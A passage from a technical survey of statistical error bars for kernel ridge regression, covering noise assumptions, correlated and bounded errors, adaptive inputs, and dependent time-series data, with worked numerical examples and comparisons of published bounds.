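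A simple case is the average of 100 readings, where every weight is 0.01. Suppose that the errors have standard deviation 0.2. The allowances are then as follows:

| What the user knows about the errors | Allowance at δ = 0.05 | Allowance at δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian with σ = 0.2 | 0.054 | 0.078 |
| Sub-exponential (squares of Gaussians, shifted to mean zero) | 0.077 | 0.110 |
| Never above 1 in absolute value | 0.079 | 0.129 |
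| Standard deviation only | 0.089 | 0.632 |

An allowance based only on the standard deviation is not much wider than the sub-Gaussian one at δ = 0.05, but it is eight times as wide at δ = 0.001, because it grows like 1/√δ while the others grow with the logarithm of 1/δ. Knowledge of the tails therefore matters most in safety applications, which usually need small δ.

If the errors are bounded, the user can also ignore their standard deviation and treat them as sub-Gaussian with σ = m. In the example, this gives an allowance of 0.27 at δ = 0.05, more than three times the 0.079 in the table. Using the standard deviation gives a smaller allowance when there are many small weights. With a single reading, the term with ‖h‖_∞ dominates, and the sub-Gaussian allowance is smaller.

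### From one input to all inputs

To cover every input and every sample size, Teutsch and colleagues lay a grid of Z points over the domain so that each input lies within a distance ζ of a grid point. They spend half of δ on the grid and divide it equally among the points. They also divide δ among the sample sizes, giving size t the share 6/(π²t²), because these shares sum to 1. For sub-Gaussian errors, the factor √(2 ln(2/δ)) then becomes

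√( 2 ln(4Zπ²t²/(6δ)) ).

An input x between grid points has slightly different weights from its nearest grid point z. The noise terms at x and z differ by

(k_t(x) − k_t(z))ᵀ(K_t + λI)⁻¹ε.

If the kernel changes by at most Lζ over a distance ζ, this difference is at most Lζ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of (K_t + λI)⁻¹ε. Each entry is also a weighted sum of errors, so the same inequality bounds it, and the other half of δ covers the probability that any of these t bounds fails. Another small term accounts for the difference between ‖h_t(z)‖ and ‖h_t(x)‖.

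The grid can be extremely fine without loosening the bound much. A cube with side r in d dimensions needs at most (1 + √d·r/(2ζ))^d points, so ln Z grows only like d ln(1/ζ). For the kernel exp(−(x − x')²) on the interval from 0 to 10, with 1,000 measurements, δ = 0.001 and σ² = λ = 0.01, a grid with ζ of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ keeps all the extra terms near 0.001. The factor in front of σ‖h_t(x)‖ is then 9.1, compared with 3.9 for a single input and a single sample size.

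The published proof assumes that the columns of (K_t + λI)⁻¹ have length at most 1, which is guaranteed only if λ ≥ 1. For smaller λ the length can reach 1/λ, so the corresponding term must be multiplied by 1/λ. This correction has little effect because a finer grid can compensate for it. In the example, where λ = 0.01, a grid a hundred times finer raises the factor from 9.1 to 9.6.

The grid argument becomes impractical when only the standard deviation of the errors is known, because its factor then grows like √Z instead of √(ln Z). For the grid in the example, the factor would be about 800 million. A coarser grid lowers the factor but increases the terms for the space between grid points. Teutsch and colleagues therefore suggest using only the guarantee at a single input, or truncating the outputs.

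Truncation, which Chowdhury and Gopalan proposed for kernel bandits in 2019, replaces every output above a threshold by zero before the regression. The resulting outputs are bounded and therefore sub-Gaussian. If the mean square of the outputs is at most v, the threshold for the t-th output is √v·t^(1/4), which is high enough to limit the bias from the zeroed outputs. The allowance again grows with ln Z under a root, but it is also proportional to the threshold, so it depends on the size of the outputs instead of the size of the errors and gains a factor t^(1/4) as data accumulate.

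Teutsch and colleagues compared the integrals of several of these bars over the domain, in a test with sub-exponential errors of standard deviation 0.014. The integral of their sub-exponential bar was more than 100 times smaller than that of Chowdhury and Gopalan's bar, and more than ten times smaller than that of the version that combines truncation with the grid. Much of this gap is specific to this test, where both truncated bars used a bound of about 2 on the size of the outputs, over a hundred times the typical error. Truncation would compare better if noise made up most of the output.

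### Why the gains require fixed inputs

These theorems treat every input as fixed, so they do not apply when earlier outputs influence the choice of inputs. The slow growth of the factor with t is therefore compatible with Lattimore's lower bound, which concerns inputs that depend on past errors.

The restriction also excludes safe Bayesian optimisation, which picks each input using the previous outputs. Teutsch and colleagues mention this application as a reason to want coverage at all sample sizes. The theorems do cover preset schedules, random sampling and rules that choose inputs using only the predictive width.

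In each of 100 runs of their comparison with Abbasi-Yadkori's bar, Teutsch and colleagues drew 1,000 inputs uniformly at random from a cube with side 10 in one, two or three dimensions. They set B = 5 and δ = 0.001, used the squared exponential kernel with bandwidth 1, and assumed errors of at most 0.1 with standard deviation 0.02. In one dimension they also tried error limits of 0.01 and 1. They measured each bar by its integral over the cube.

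The new bars gave a smaller region than Abbasi-Yadkori's in all these settings, and the relative gain grew with the dimension. The grid needs more points in higher dimensions, but here that raises the factor only from 9.1 in one dimension to about 13 in three. Abbasi-Yadkori's corresponding factor, which contains the log determinant, could reach 68 if all 1,000 points were far apart. A cube in three dimensions also has much more space far from any data, where his noise allowance is largest. The gain was larger with shorter bandwidths for the same reasons. With a linear kernel in one dimension, where the data can span only one direction, the two bars were about equally wide.

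Teutsch and colleagues also tested a 2021 bar by Fiedler and colleagues, which uses the same weights ‖h_t(x)‖ but bounds the length of the whole error vector. That length grows like √t, and so does the factor. With δ divided among the sample sizes as above, the older bar's factor is 7.5 at t = 10 and 36.5 at t = 1,000, while the grid factor is 8.0 and 9.1. The older bar was therefore up to 7.5% narrower on average when there were few data, but became the wider one as the data grew. Using the standard deviation of the bounded errors helped mainly in one dimension with many points, where many weights are similar and small.

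### Correlated errors

Teutsch and colleagues describe the dependence between errors by a matrix C such that, for every vector c,

E[exp(cᵀε)] ≤ exp(½cᵀCc).

For jointly Gaussian errors with mean zero, C can be the covariance matrix. Setting c to a multiple of h_t(x) shows that the noise term is sub-Gaussian with √(h_t(x)ᵀC h_t(x)) in place of σ‖h_t(x)‖. The rest of the argument, including the grid, needs almost no change. For independent errors C = σ²I, and this gives the earlier bar.

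In the two-point example, both weights at x = 0.5 are 0.475. If the errors are independent, the noise allowance for this one input, fixed in advance, is 0.18 and the error bar is ±0.40. If the errors have correlation 0.9, the allowance rises to 0.25 and the error bar to ±0.47.

Correlation can also make an error bar narrower. At x = 3 the weights are −0.057 and 0.136. Because they have opposite signs, an error shared by both readings partly cancels, and the noise allowance falls from 0.040 to 0.024. A shared error widens the bar when the prediction adds the readings and narrows it when the prediction takes their difference, as it does when extrapolating a trend.

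The user must know C, or a matrix C̄ for which C̄ − C has no negative eigenvalue. If the errors are jointly sub-Gaussian and only σ is known, C̄ = tσ²I is valid, because the diagonal entries of C are at most σ² and its largest eigenvalue is at most their sum, tσ². This choice multiplies the noise allowance by √t. In the two-point example it gives ±0.48, hardly more than for correlation 0.9. With 100 readings the allowance becomes ten times as wide, which removes the benefit of averaging. The theorem does not allow for mistakes in C, so the stated guarantee no longer applies if the user estimates C from the same data.

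### Small variance with adaptively chosen inputs

The self-normalised inequality allows the inputs to depend on past results, but it accounts for the size of the errors only through a sub-Gaussian σ. This makes the bound loose when errors are usually tiny and occasionally large. If a customer buys with probability 1%, the error in a yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of about 0.1 but can come close to 1. The usual choice for errors bounded by 1 is σ = 1, about ten times the standard deviation.

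Earlier variance-based inequalities for finite-dimensional problems depend explicitly on the number of dimensions, so they are vacuous for the squared exponential kernel. Three recent works remove this explicit dependence. All three assume that each error has mean zero given the record. Below, τ_i is the standard deviation of ε_i given the record and, as before, √Q_t is the length of the accumulated noise S_t relative to the data.

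Martinez-Taboada, Gonzalez and Ramdas (2026), in *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity*, require that, for every integer q ≥ 2,

E[ |ε_i|^q | F_{i−1} ] ≤ ½ q! b^(q−2) τ_i².

This is the Bernstein condition. Errors bounded by 1 satisfy it with b = 1/3, and many unbounded sub-exponential errors satisfy it too. The proof does not average over directions, which was the step that needed sub-Gaussian tails. It follows the length √Q_t itself and shows that cosh(γ√Q_t) has an expected growth factor of at most

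1 + g_i² E[ exp(γ|ε_i|) − γ|ε_i| − 1 | F_{i−1} ],

where g_i is the length of k(x_i, ·) relative to the data up to and including x_i. There is no term proportional to γ because the errors have mean zero. Adding x_i to the data also changes the yardstick, but only in the direction that makes earlier noise look smaller. Dividing by the growth factors gives a supermartingale, and Ville's inequality completes the argument.

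For a number of rounds n fixed in advance, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all t ≤ n,

√Q_t ≤ b ln(2/δ) + C√(2 ln(2/δ)),

where C² is a constant that Σᵢ τ_i²g_i² can never exceed. With the width s at x_i just before its measurement, g_i² equals (s²/λ)/(1 + s²/λ), which is at most ln(1 + s²/λ). The sum of the g_i² is therefore at most the log determinant, and the same error bar as before follows, with a new multiplier.

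In the earlier example with ten features, 1,000 measurements, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the sum of the g_i² is at most 42. For errors bounded by 1 with constant standard deviation τ, the new limit on √Q_t is 1.2 + 17.6τ, compared with 7.2 from the self-normalised inequality with σ = 1. The new limit is 3.0 at τ = 0.1, less than half the old one, and the two are equal at τ of about 0.34. At τ = 1 the new limit is 18.8, larger than the old one because it multiplies the log determinant by ln(2/δ), while the older inequality adds the two.

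Martinez-Taboada and colleagues also give versions that do not require n to be fixed in advance, but are looser by a logarithmic factor. These versions require bounded errors and have no closed form, so the user must solve for the limit numerically. One of them replaces a constant but unknown variance with an upper estimate from the data, which uses part of δ.

*Generalized Kernelized Bandits* addresses outputs whose variance depends on the input, as it does for yes-or-no outcomes. Its inequality normalises the noise by

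W_t = Σᵢ τ_i² k(x_i, ·) ⊗ k(x_i, ·),

the sum V_t with each reading weighted by its variance, where ⊗ denotes the outer product. The log determinant becomes ln det(I + W_t/λ), so readings with little noise add little to it. The price is a large constant, since the main term is √(73 ln det(I + W_t/λ)) times the root of a logarithm. With τ = 0.1 in the ten-feature example, the resulting limit on √Q_t is about 53, so the older inequality gives a much narrower bar. The new one serves to prove how regret grows when the noise varies. With the older inequality, the main term of the regret would depend on how flat the link between f* and the mean reward is at its flattest point.

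Akhavan, Shidani and Ayoub (2025), in *A dimension-free Bernstein-type inequality for self-normalised martingales*, use the same weighted sum W_t. Their proof keeps a finite set of directions and adds a direction once the data in that direction reach the level λ. It applies a variance-dependent, finite-dimensional inequality to these directions and Abbasi-Yadkori's inequality to the rest, where few data have accumulated. The number of directions in the set stays below a multiple of the information gain, which takes the place of the dimension.

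With λ fixed, the bound from Akhavan and colleagues grows like the log determinant instead of its square root, a weakness that Martinez-Taboada and colleagues point out. Akhavan and colleagues recover square-root growth in a corollary by letting λ grow with the information gain. The corollary adds a term of order ln ln t and has a leading constant of 100, though they expect that longer proofs could reduce their constants considerably.

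| Inequality | Assumption on the errors | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Martinez-Taboada and colleagues | Bernstein condition; errors may be unbounded | n and a cap on the accumulated variance fixed in advance |
| *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* | Bounded; the input determines the variance | Bounded kernel |
| Akhavan and colleagues | At most 1 in absolute value | k(x, x) ≤ 1 and λ ≥ 1 |

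All three reduce the noise level that multiplies the log determinant or the information gain, but they still depend on that term, as one would expect from the lower bound for adaptively chosen inputs.

### Errors with a known limit and no probability law

If the user knows only a limit m on the size of each error, a worst-case bound replaces the probabilistic ones. The true function is certain to be among the functions that have norm at most B and pass within m of every output, so f*(x) lies between the smallest and largest values that these functions take at x.

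The split into gaps and noise gives a simple outer limit for this interval, with the noise term at its largest possible size:

B√( s_t(x)² − λ‖h_t(x)‖² ) + mΣᵢ|hᵢ|.

With m = 0.1 in the two-point example, the noise allowance at x = 0.5 is 0.095 and the bar is ±0.31. The bar for independent errors is ±0.40, which is wider because a firm limit of 0.1 is a stronger assumption than sub-Gaussian tails with σ = 0.1. With t equal weights, the worst case is √t times m‖h_t(x)‖, while the factor for independent errors is 2.72 at δ = 0.05, so the bar for independent errors is narrower from eight readings on.

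The exact interval is the solution of a convex optimisation problem, which Scharnhorst and colleagues formulated in 2022 for a limit on each error. Lahr and colleagues solved the case of a limit on the sum of squared errors in 2025. Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, cover both cases and extend them to functions with several outputs. They give each reading its own regularisation constant λ_j. Every function in the set satisfies

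‖f‖² + Σⱼ (f(x_j) − y_j)²/λ_j ≤ B² + Σⱼ m²/λ_j,

which describes one ellipsoid around a ridge prediction. With Λ for the diagonal matrix of the λ_j, the upper limit for f*(x) is

μ_Λ(x) + s_Λ(x) √( B² + Σⱼ m²/λ_j − yᵀ(K_t + Λ)⁻¹y ).

This is Flynn and Reeb's dual bound with one constant λ_j per observation instead of a single α, and with known bounds on the errors in place of R_t². Every choice of the λ_j gives a valid bound, and the smallest such bound is exact. Because these bounds involve no probability, the user can try any number of values after seeing the data and keep the narrowest error bar.

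A cheaper alternative comes from Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*. As Lahr and colleagues restate it, the bar is s_t(x) times a reduced norm bound, plus mΣᵢ|hᵢ|. The reduction uses the outputs. If they already force f* to have a large norm, less of B remains for surprises between the measurements. For the two points at x = 0.5, with |f*| ≤ 1 known in advance, the intervals are:

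| Worst-case bound | Interval for f*(0.5) |
|---|---|
| Split into gaps and noise, λ = 0.25 | 0.30 to 0.93 |
| Reed and colleagues, λ = 0.25 | 0.21 to 1 |
| Reed and colleagues, λ = 0.01 | 0.46 to 0.96 |
| Lahr and colleagues, both λ_j = 0.25 | 0.32 to 0.92 |
| Exact | 0.48 to 0.90 |

Lahr and colleagues compared such bounds on a simulated drone in a vertical plane, estimating its two acceleration components as functions of its tilt angle. Wind disturbed the measurements by up to 4.0 units horizontally and 0.5 vertically. The older methods accept only one noise limit per reading, so they had to use 4.0 for both components. On a scale where 0 is the exact bound and 1 is the bound known without any data, with 1,000 measurements, Scharnhorst's method averaged 0.19 and the closed form of Reed and colleagues averaged 0.71. They took an average of 2.7 and 0.05 seconds to compute, respectively.

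Solving the full problem exactly, with the direction-dependent limits, took about 300 seconds on average. A gradient search over the λ_j, stopped after 100 steps, took 5 seconds and reached 0.15. It had not converged, because more than 95% of the best λ_j were infinite. An infinite λ_j removes its reading from the formula, so nearly all the readings did not affect the worst case at any given input.

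### When worst-case bars stop shrinking

The worst-case bounds hold for errors that are biased, correlated or chosen by an adversary, and for any way of choosing the inputs. They also hold if the user keeps only some of the data to save computing time, even if that selection depends on the outputs. Lahr and colleagues contrast this with probabilistic bounds, whose theorems cover only growing data sets.

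When the noise is only assumed to be bounded, more data may not narrow the interval. Suppose that f* is the function 0.9k(·, 1) from the two-point example, that the noise bound is m = 0.1 and the norm bound is B = 1, and that every measurement is exact. For any input x, the functions f* + 0.1k(·, x) and f* − 0.1k(·, x) have norm at most 1 and never differ from f* by more than 0.1. Both are therefore consistent with all the measurements, however many there are, so the interval at x always contains f*(x) ± 0.1.

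Errors that vary and sometimes come close to both limits are far more informative. If t readings of a constant have errors spread evenly between −m and m, the constant must lie between the largest reading minus m and the smallest reading plus m. With 100 readings, this interval is on average about ±0.02m, compared with ±0.11m for an ordinary 95% interval for the average. Only the largest and smallest readings affect the interval, which is consistent with the drone simulation, where a large share of the readings were irrelevant.

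Because the bound relies on extreme errors, it is sensitive to m. A single error beyond the assumed limit can push the interval off the true value, and more readings cannot correct this. The mistake is sometimes detectable. For example, an output of 1.2 is impossible if m = 0.1 and |f*| ≤ 1. In the formula with the λ_j, a negative number under the root means that no function meets all the conditions. But if m is only slightly too small, some functions often remain in the set, and the interval is then too narrow with no sign that anything is wrong.

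## Time series whose dependence fades

Error bars for adaptively chosen inputs can remain valid despite the dependence in a time series. If x_{i+1} = f*(x_i) + ε_i, where the errors ε_i are sub-Gaussian with mean zero given the past, the martingale bound and Abbasi-Yadkori's error bar apply unchanged.

The error bar can be valid even if the system never settles down. A random walk, x_{i+1} = x_i + ε_i, can move arbitrarily far from its starting point and keeps every past shock in full, but its error bar is still valid with the kernel k(x, x') = xx' and B = 1.

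Düker and Waterbury (2025), in *Kernel Estimation for Nonlinear Dynamics*, analyse the same kind of system differently. They assume that f* is bounded and that the errors are sub-Gaussian with a suitable density, so the series settles quickly into a long-run distribution. Their theorem bounds the largest error over all inputs by the sum of a noise term of order √(t ln t)/λ and the bias that the method would have with unlimited data at the same λ/t. Even if the errors are bounded and f* is much smoother than a typical member of the RKHS, this sum falls only like t^(−1/6), up to logarithms, so a hundredfold increase in data roughly halves it. The theorem does not specify its constants, so a user cannot compute the bound. For this system, the older martingale bound is more useful and requires weaker assumptions.

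Mixing assumptions help when the errors themselves are dependent, for example because a sensor drifts or the regression omits relevant inputs. If tomorrow's temperature depends on the whole past week but the regression uses only today's, the error contains the effect of the other six days, which can be partly predicted from the record. Mixing also matters for guarantees on the average error over future inputs. That average is taken over the long-run distribution of the series, so the data must be representative of that distribution.

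### Measuring how fast the dependence fades

A series is stationary if the joint distribution of any stretch does not depend on when the stretch starts. For a stationary series, the β-mixing coefficient at lag a is

β(a) = E[ sup_A |P(A | past) − P(A)| ],

where A ranges over all events that lie a or more steps in the future. It is the largest change that knowing the past can make to the probability of such an event, averaged over possible pasts. The series is β-mixing if β(a) tends to zero as a grows.

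Suppose a machine runs either hot or cold and switches with probability 5% each minute. If it is hot now, the chance that it is hot *a* minutes later is ½ + ½·0.9^*a*, and the long-run chance is ½. Hence β(*a*) = ½·0.9^*a*, which is 0.45 after one minute and 0.0005 after 65 minutes.

The φ-mixing coefficient uses the worst possible past instead of the average one, so φ-mixing is a stronger assumption. τ-mixing is less restrictive because its coefficient compares only the expected values of functions of a single future observation, and only functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance.

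The series x_{i+1} = x_i/2 + ξ_i, where ξ_i is 0 or ½ with equal chance, is τ-mixing but not β-mixing. Each step shifts the binary digits of x one place to the right and puts a random digit in front. Each observation therefore contains all the digits of earlier ones, so β(a) = 1 for every lag a. But the effect of the starting value halves at every step, so the τ-mixing coefficient is at most 2^(−a). The distant digits barely change the value of a smooth kernel, so τ-mixing is often enough for kernel methods.

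### Cutting the series into blocks

The standard way to use mixing is to cut the series into blocks. Suppose we have 1,000 stationary observations between 0 and 1, with β(a) at most exp(−a/10), a bound the hot-and-cold machine satisfies. We want to know how far their average can be from the long-run mean.

We can cut the series into consecutive blocks of 65 observations and assign them alternately to two halves. Each half gets seven blocks, with 90 observations left over. Neighbouring blocks in the same half lie 65 steps apart, so they are nearly independent. Treating a half's blocks as fully independent changes the probability of any event by at most the number of blocks minus one, times β at the gap, by a lemma of Yu that Mohri and Rostamizadeh restate in *Stability Bounds for Non-i.i.d. Processes*. For each half, this bound is 6 × exp(−6.5) ≈ 0.009.

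The seven block averages in a half can now be treated as independent numbers between 0 and 1. The two halves have used 0.018 of the total failure probability of 0.05, which leaves 0.016 for each. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded independent variables, then limits the error to √(ln(2/0.016)/14) ≈ 0.59. This bound is vacuous, since guessing 0.5 without data is wrong by at most 0.5. With 1,000 independent observations, the limit would be 0.043.

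The effective sample size is thus about seven. The argument assumes nothing about the observations inside a block, so 65 of them count as one. Shorter blocks would give more units but a higher price:

| Block length | Blocks per half | Probability cost per half | 95% limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | above 1 | none |
| 40 | 12 | 0.20 | none |
| 65 | 7 | 0.009 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.0002 | 0.66 |

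Blocking gives a wider interval than necessary here. Machine readings taken *a* minutes apart have correlation 0.9^*a*, so 1,000 readings are about as informative as 53 independent ones. An approximate 95% interval would be ±0.13.

The limit is lower for longer series because the block length needs to grow only with the logarithm of the series length. With 10,000 observations, blocks of 88 give 56 blocks per half with a similar penalty for dependence, and the limit falls to 0.21.

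The user must also know the mixing rate, which is hard to check from one series. If the dependence fades half as fast as assumed, so that β(a) is exp(−a/20), then with blocks of 65 each half adds 0.23 to the bound on the failure probability instead of 0.009. The argument then guarantees only about 50% coverage for an interval that the user believes has 95% coverage.

### A bar at a chosen input from blocks

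Blocking also gives an error bar for kernel ridge regression with dependent errors. The noise enters through S_t = Σᵢ ε_i k(x_i, ·), a sum of functions in the RKHS. *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (Zaytsev, Koldasbayeva and Serov, 2026) uses blocking to bound the norm of such sums. The proof replaces the block sums with independent copies and applies a version of Hoeffding's inequality for Hilbert spaces.

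The noise term at x is the inner product of S_t with A_t⁻¹k(x, ·), where A_t = V_t + λI as before. The length of that function is √(s_t(x)² − λ‖h_t(x)‖²)/λ, so

|f*(x) − μ_t(x)| ≤ √( s_t(x)² − λ‖h_t(x)‖² ) · ( B + ‖S_t‖/λ ).

Suppose that k(x, x) = 1, that no error exceeds 0.1 in absolute value and that each error has mean zero given its own input. With 1,000 observations and blocks of 65, the 95% limit on ‖S_t‖ is 116, which is vacuous because ‖S_t‖ can never exceed 100. With 10,000 observations and blocks of 88, the limit is 422, below the maximum possible value of 1,000.

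If the unknown function is constant and λ = B = 1, the second limit gives an error bar of ±0.042, while the self-normalised inequality gives ±0.004 for fresh errors with σ = 0.1. The gap widens when the function varies. If the 10,000 observations are split evenly among 25 inputs, so far apart that the kernel between them is practically zero, each input has 400 observations. The error bar from the blocking bound is then at least 422/401, or about ±1.05, at each input, which is vacuous for B = 1. The blocking bound limits the total noise but not how it is distributed across inputs, so the bar at each input must allow for all the noise occurring there.

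### Average error under mixing

Most theorems for mixing data bound the average error. Mohri and Rostamizadeh gave such a bound for kernel ridge regression in 2007, using stability. An algorithm is stable if replacing one training point changes its loss on any other point only slightly. For kernel ridge regression with k(x, x) ≤ 1 and outputs between 0 and 1, the squared error changes by at most 2/λ. They can therefore delete the last few training points before a test point with little change in the loss, and the gap this leaves makes the test point almost independent of the remaining data.

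Their guarantee covers the error on future observations given the observed history. Earlier studies assumed that test points were independent of the training data, which is unrealistic for forecasting.

For φ-mixing coefficients that fall like a^(−p) with p > 1, Mohri and Rostamizadeh conclude in a corollary that future error exceeds training error by at most an amount of order 1/√t when λ/t is constant. Their general theorem does not imply this rate, which is the one for independent data. The corollary omits a factor in one of the theorem's terms, the length of the gap, which must grow like t^(1/(p+1)). With that factor included, the bound is of order t^(−(p−1)/(2(p+1))), or t^(−1/4) for p = 3. Even the corollary's bound is vacuous at realistic sample sizes. With a million observations, λ/t = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it allows future error to exceed training error by 1.5, whereas predicting zero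 everywhere has a squared error of at most 1.

Blanchard and Zadorozhnyi (2017), in *Concentration of weakly dependent Banach-valued sums and applications to statistical learning methods*, instead put every a-th observation into the same group, so that 1,000 observations with a = 20 form 20 groups of 50. Neighbouring members of a group are 20 steps apart, and their remaining dependence adds a small bias to the bound rather than increasing its failure probability. The effective sample size ℓ is the largest group size for which this bias is no larger than the ordinary sampling error.

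For 1,000 readings of the hot-and-cold machine, ℓ is 52, close to the 53 calculated from the correlations. In general, ℓ is of order t/ln t if the mixing coefficient falls exponentially, and t^(2p/(2p+1)) if it falls like a^(−p).

The effective sample size of 52 cannot simply replace t in a textbook formula, because the inequality has larger constants. Its 95% limit for the average of readings coded as 0 and 1 is 3.69 × (6.5/√ℓ + 10.5/ℓ), which is 4.1 for ℓ = 52. The limit falls below 0.5 only when ℓ reaches about 2,450, which takes about 93,000 readings. Comparing an effective sample size of seven from one inequality with one of 52 from another therefore also requires comparing the constants.

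For kernel ridge regression, Blanchard and Zadorozhnyi assume a stationary τ-mixing series, bounded outputs, a smooth kernel and a true function in the RKHS. The noise terms may be dependent, as long as each has mean zero given its own input. If the τ-mixing coefficient falls exponentially, the average error shrinks at the same rate as for independent data, up to a logarithmic factor.

Polynomial mixing slows convergence. In one setting, where the inputs vary mainly along a few directions and f* is somewhat smoother than a typical member of the RKHS, the root-mean-square error falls like t^(−2/5) for independent data, but like t^(−1/3) under polynomial mixing with p = 3 and t^(−1/4) with p = 1. Whether these slower rates are unavoidable is an open question. The theorems hold only beyond an unspecified sample size.

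Sen (2025), in *Kernel-Based Nonparametric Tests for Shape Constraints*, supplies explicit constants for the polynomial case. Sen applies the tests to finance, for example to the prediction that expected returns rise with market risk. The paper bounds the average distance between the estimate and the function the method would find with unlimited data at the same λ/t, so the bound does not include the bias. If k(x, x) can be as large as 1, the theorem requires an effective sample size of at least 900(t/λ)ln²(4/δ). For λ/t = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 this is about 173,000, or more than 470 years of daily observations. Sen bases the tests themselves on asymptotic theory.

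### Several noisy views of one signal

Data can also come in groups within which the dependence never fades. *Kernel Regression in Structured Non-IID Settings* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies n independent signals, each observed v times with fresh noise. Its main application is diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. They are trained on clean images with noise added, and learn to recover the noise from the noisy image.

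Abbasi-Yadkori's inequality applies beyond i.i.d. data, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as a tool for i.i.d. data. It fails here because the regression error does not have mean zero given the record. After one view, the record contains both the noisy image and the noise, and subtracting the noise from the noisy image gives the clean image. When the next noisy version of the same image arrives, the record determines its noise exactly, so the regression error is known before the output arrives.

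The variance part of their bound on average squared error is proportional to

r/n + (1 − r)/(nv),

where r, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly views of the same signal are related. With 100 signals and 10 views each, the 1,000 observations are worth about 526 independent ones if r = 0.1 and about 110 if r = 0.9. Extra views help when noise dominates the observations and do little when the signal does.

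A general mixing bound loses this distinction because the mixing coefficient accounts for possible dependence between views of the same signal, but not for the possibility that the dependence is weak. According to Zhang and colleagues, the bound gives an error for an average of order √(v/n), which grows with the number of views. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 0.32 in the example, compared with 0.10 from using only one of the ten views of each signal and 0.044 from their own inequality with r = 0.1.

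Zhang and colleagues also trained small neural networks to remove noise, with 128 noisy points per training step. One view per signal gave the smallest error at the two lower noise levels, but several views did better at the two higher levels. This agrees with the formula, although the theorem covers kernel ridge regression and gives only rates.

### Intervals that ignore the dependence

Zaytsev and colleagues measured how often intervals fail when they treat dependent data as independent. They estimated the average loss of a fixed predictor in a target population from labelled data collected elsewhere. Kernel mean matching does this by weighting the labelled points so that the weighted average of the functions k(x_i, ·) is close to the average of k(x, ·) over the target inputs. The interval is the weighted average loss plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

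In the simulations, the inputs were serially correlated and the target coverage was 95%. The nominal interval computes its standard error from the actual number of observations, and the corrected one uses an effective sample size. These are the shares of 300 trials in which each interval contained the true average loss:

| Observations | Nominal interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.773 | 0.943 |
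| 64 | 0.773 | 0.947 |
| 128 | 0.823 | 0.970 |
| 256 | 0.913 | 0.997 |

With 300 trials, chance alone moves the observed coverage of a correct 95% interval by about 0.013, so even 0.913 is a likely shortfall. Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that a larger sample does not fix the problem, but the table supports this only up to 256 observations, since the shortfall shrinks as the sample grows. If the correlation length stays the same, dependence alone should make the nominal variance too small by about the same factor at every sample size, so something else, perhaps poor weights in small samples, may explain part of the failures in the first rows. At 256 observations the corrected interval is too wide, at more than twice the width of the nominal one, and it almost never misses the true value.

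The correction depends on the correlation between successive losses, which can be much lower than that between successive inputs. For example, if successive one-dimensional inputs have a correlation of 0.9 and the loss varies with the input over a length scale of about a third of the inputs' standard deviation, successive losses have a correlation of only about 0.46 under the Gaussian process model that Zaytsev and colleagues use. With the same inputs, a smoother loss is more strongly correlated, so the effective sample size is smaller.

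They also tested the intervals on 250 windows of data from each of three monitoring networks. Before the correction, the intervals contained the average loss in 90.0% of windows for fine-particle pollution, 74.4% for ozone and 50.4% for weather stations. The correction raised these figures to 94.4%, 88.4% and 71.2%. Widening an interval cannot remove bias caused by differences between the labelled and target stations.

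Their theorem gives an interval with a finite-sample guarantee, whereas the nominal and corrected intervals rely on a large-sample approximation. The theorem's interval covered the true value in every simulated trial, but its half-width was 5.1 for losses between 0 and 1.

### From average error to error at a chosen input

All these intervals concern averages, which can be small even when the error at a single input is large. A norm bound limits how large that error can be. Suppose that f* and the prediction each have norm at most 1 under the squared exponential kernel with bandwidth 1, so their difference has norm at most 2. If the difference is 0.5 at x, the reproducing property keeps it above 0.25 at every input within 0.088 of x. An average squared error smaller than 0.25² times the probability of that neighbourhood therefore rules out an error of 0.5 at x.

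For inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 10, the required average squared error is 0.0011 at any x not close to an end. In a three-dimensional cube with side 10, it is about 2 × 10⁻⁷. If the series never enters the neighbourhood of x, that neighbourhood has probability zero and the average gives no information about the error there.

The same difficulty arises when a learner chooses decisions using data that someone else logged. Lin, Miao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions*, use kernel ridge regression to predict the long-run reward of each possible action, then pick the one with the highest prediction. They point out that a small prediction error on logged data does not guarantee a small error at the chosen actions, so they add a coverage condition. It requires the logged data to distinguish between the relevant prediction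 errors, and the chosen actions to be smooth enough not to amplify errors in directions that the data cover poorly.

In the main example, every chosen action lies outside the range of the logged actions, but the reward is linear in the action, so the data still constrain the reward there. The error at the chosen actions is at most of the order of the 8/9 power of the error at the logged actions. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 at the logged actions gives a bound of about 0.017 at the chosen ones.

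Averages over a long-run distribution also stop being meaningful if the distribution keeps changing, as it does when a machine wears out. Chen, Li and Zhang (2024), in *Online Regularized Statistical Learning in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space With Non-Stationary Data*, drop stationarity and prove that an online version of the method still converges to f*. They assume that the data in every time window of a fixed length provide information in all directions of the RKHS, and that the regularised solution changes slowly. They also assume that the errors have mean zero given the past and bounded variance. The theorem gives no error bar at any finite time, but if the errors are also sub-Gaussian, Abbasi-Yadkori's error bar applies to the ordinary ridge prediction.

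## The assumption that the kernel and the norm bound are right

Most of the error bars in the previous sections require the user to supply a kernel whose RKHS contains f* and a bound B on the norm of f*. Teutsch et al. (2026) and Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) still assume that both are known. If the RKHS does not contain f* or B is too small, the theorems do not apply, and the user may not be able to tell from the data.

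### Why the data cannot confirm B

Choose an input x_0 where nobody has measured, and subtract from k(·, x_0) its best approximation by kernels centred at the data points. What remains is the function

r = k(·, x_0) − Σᵢ wᵢ k(·, x_i), with w = K_t⁻¹k_t(x_0).

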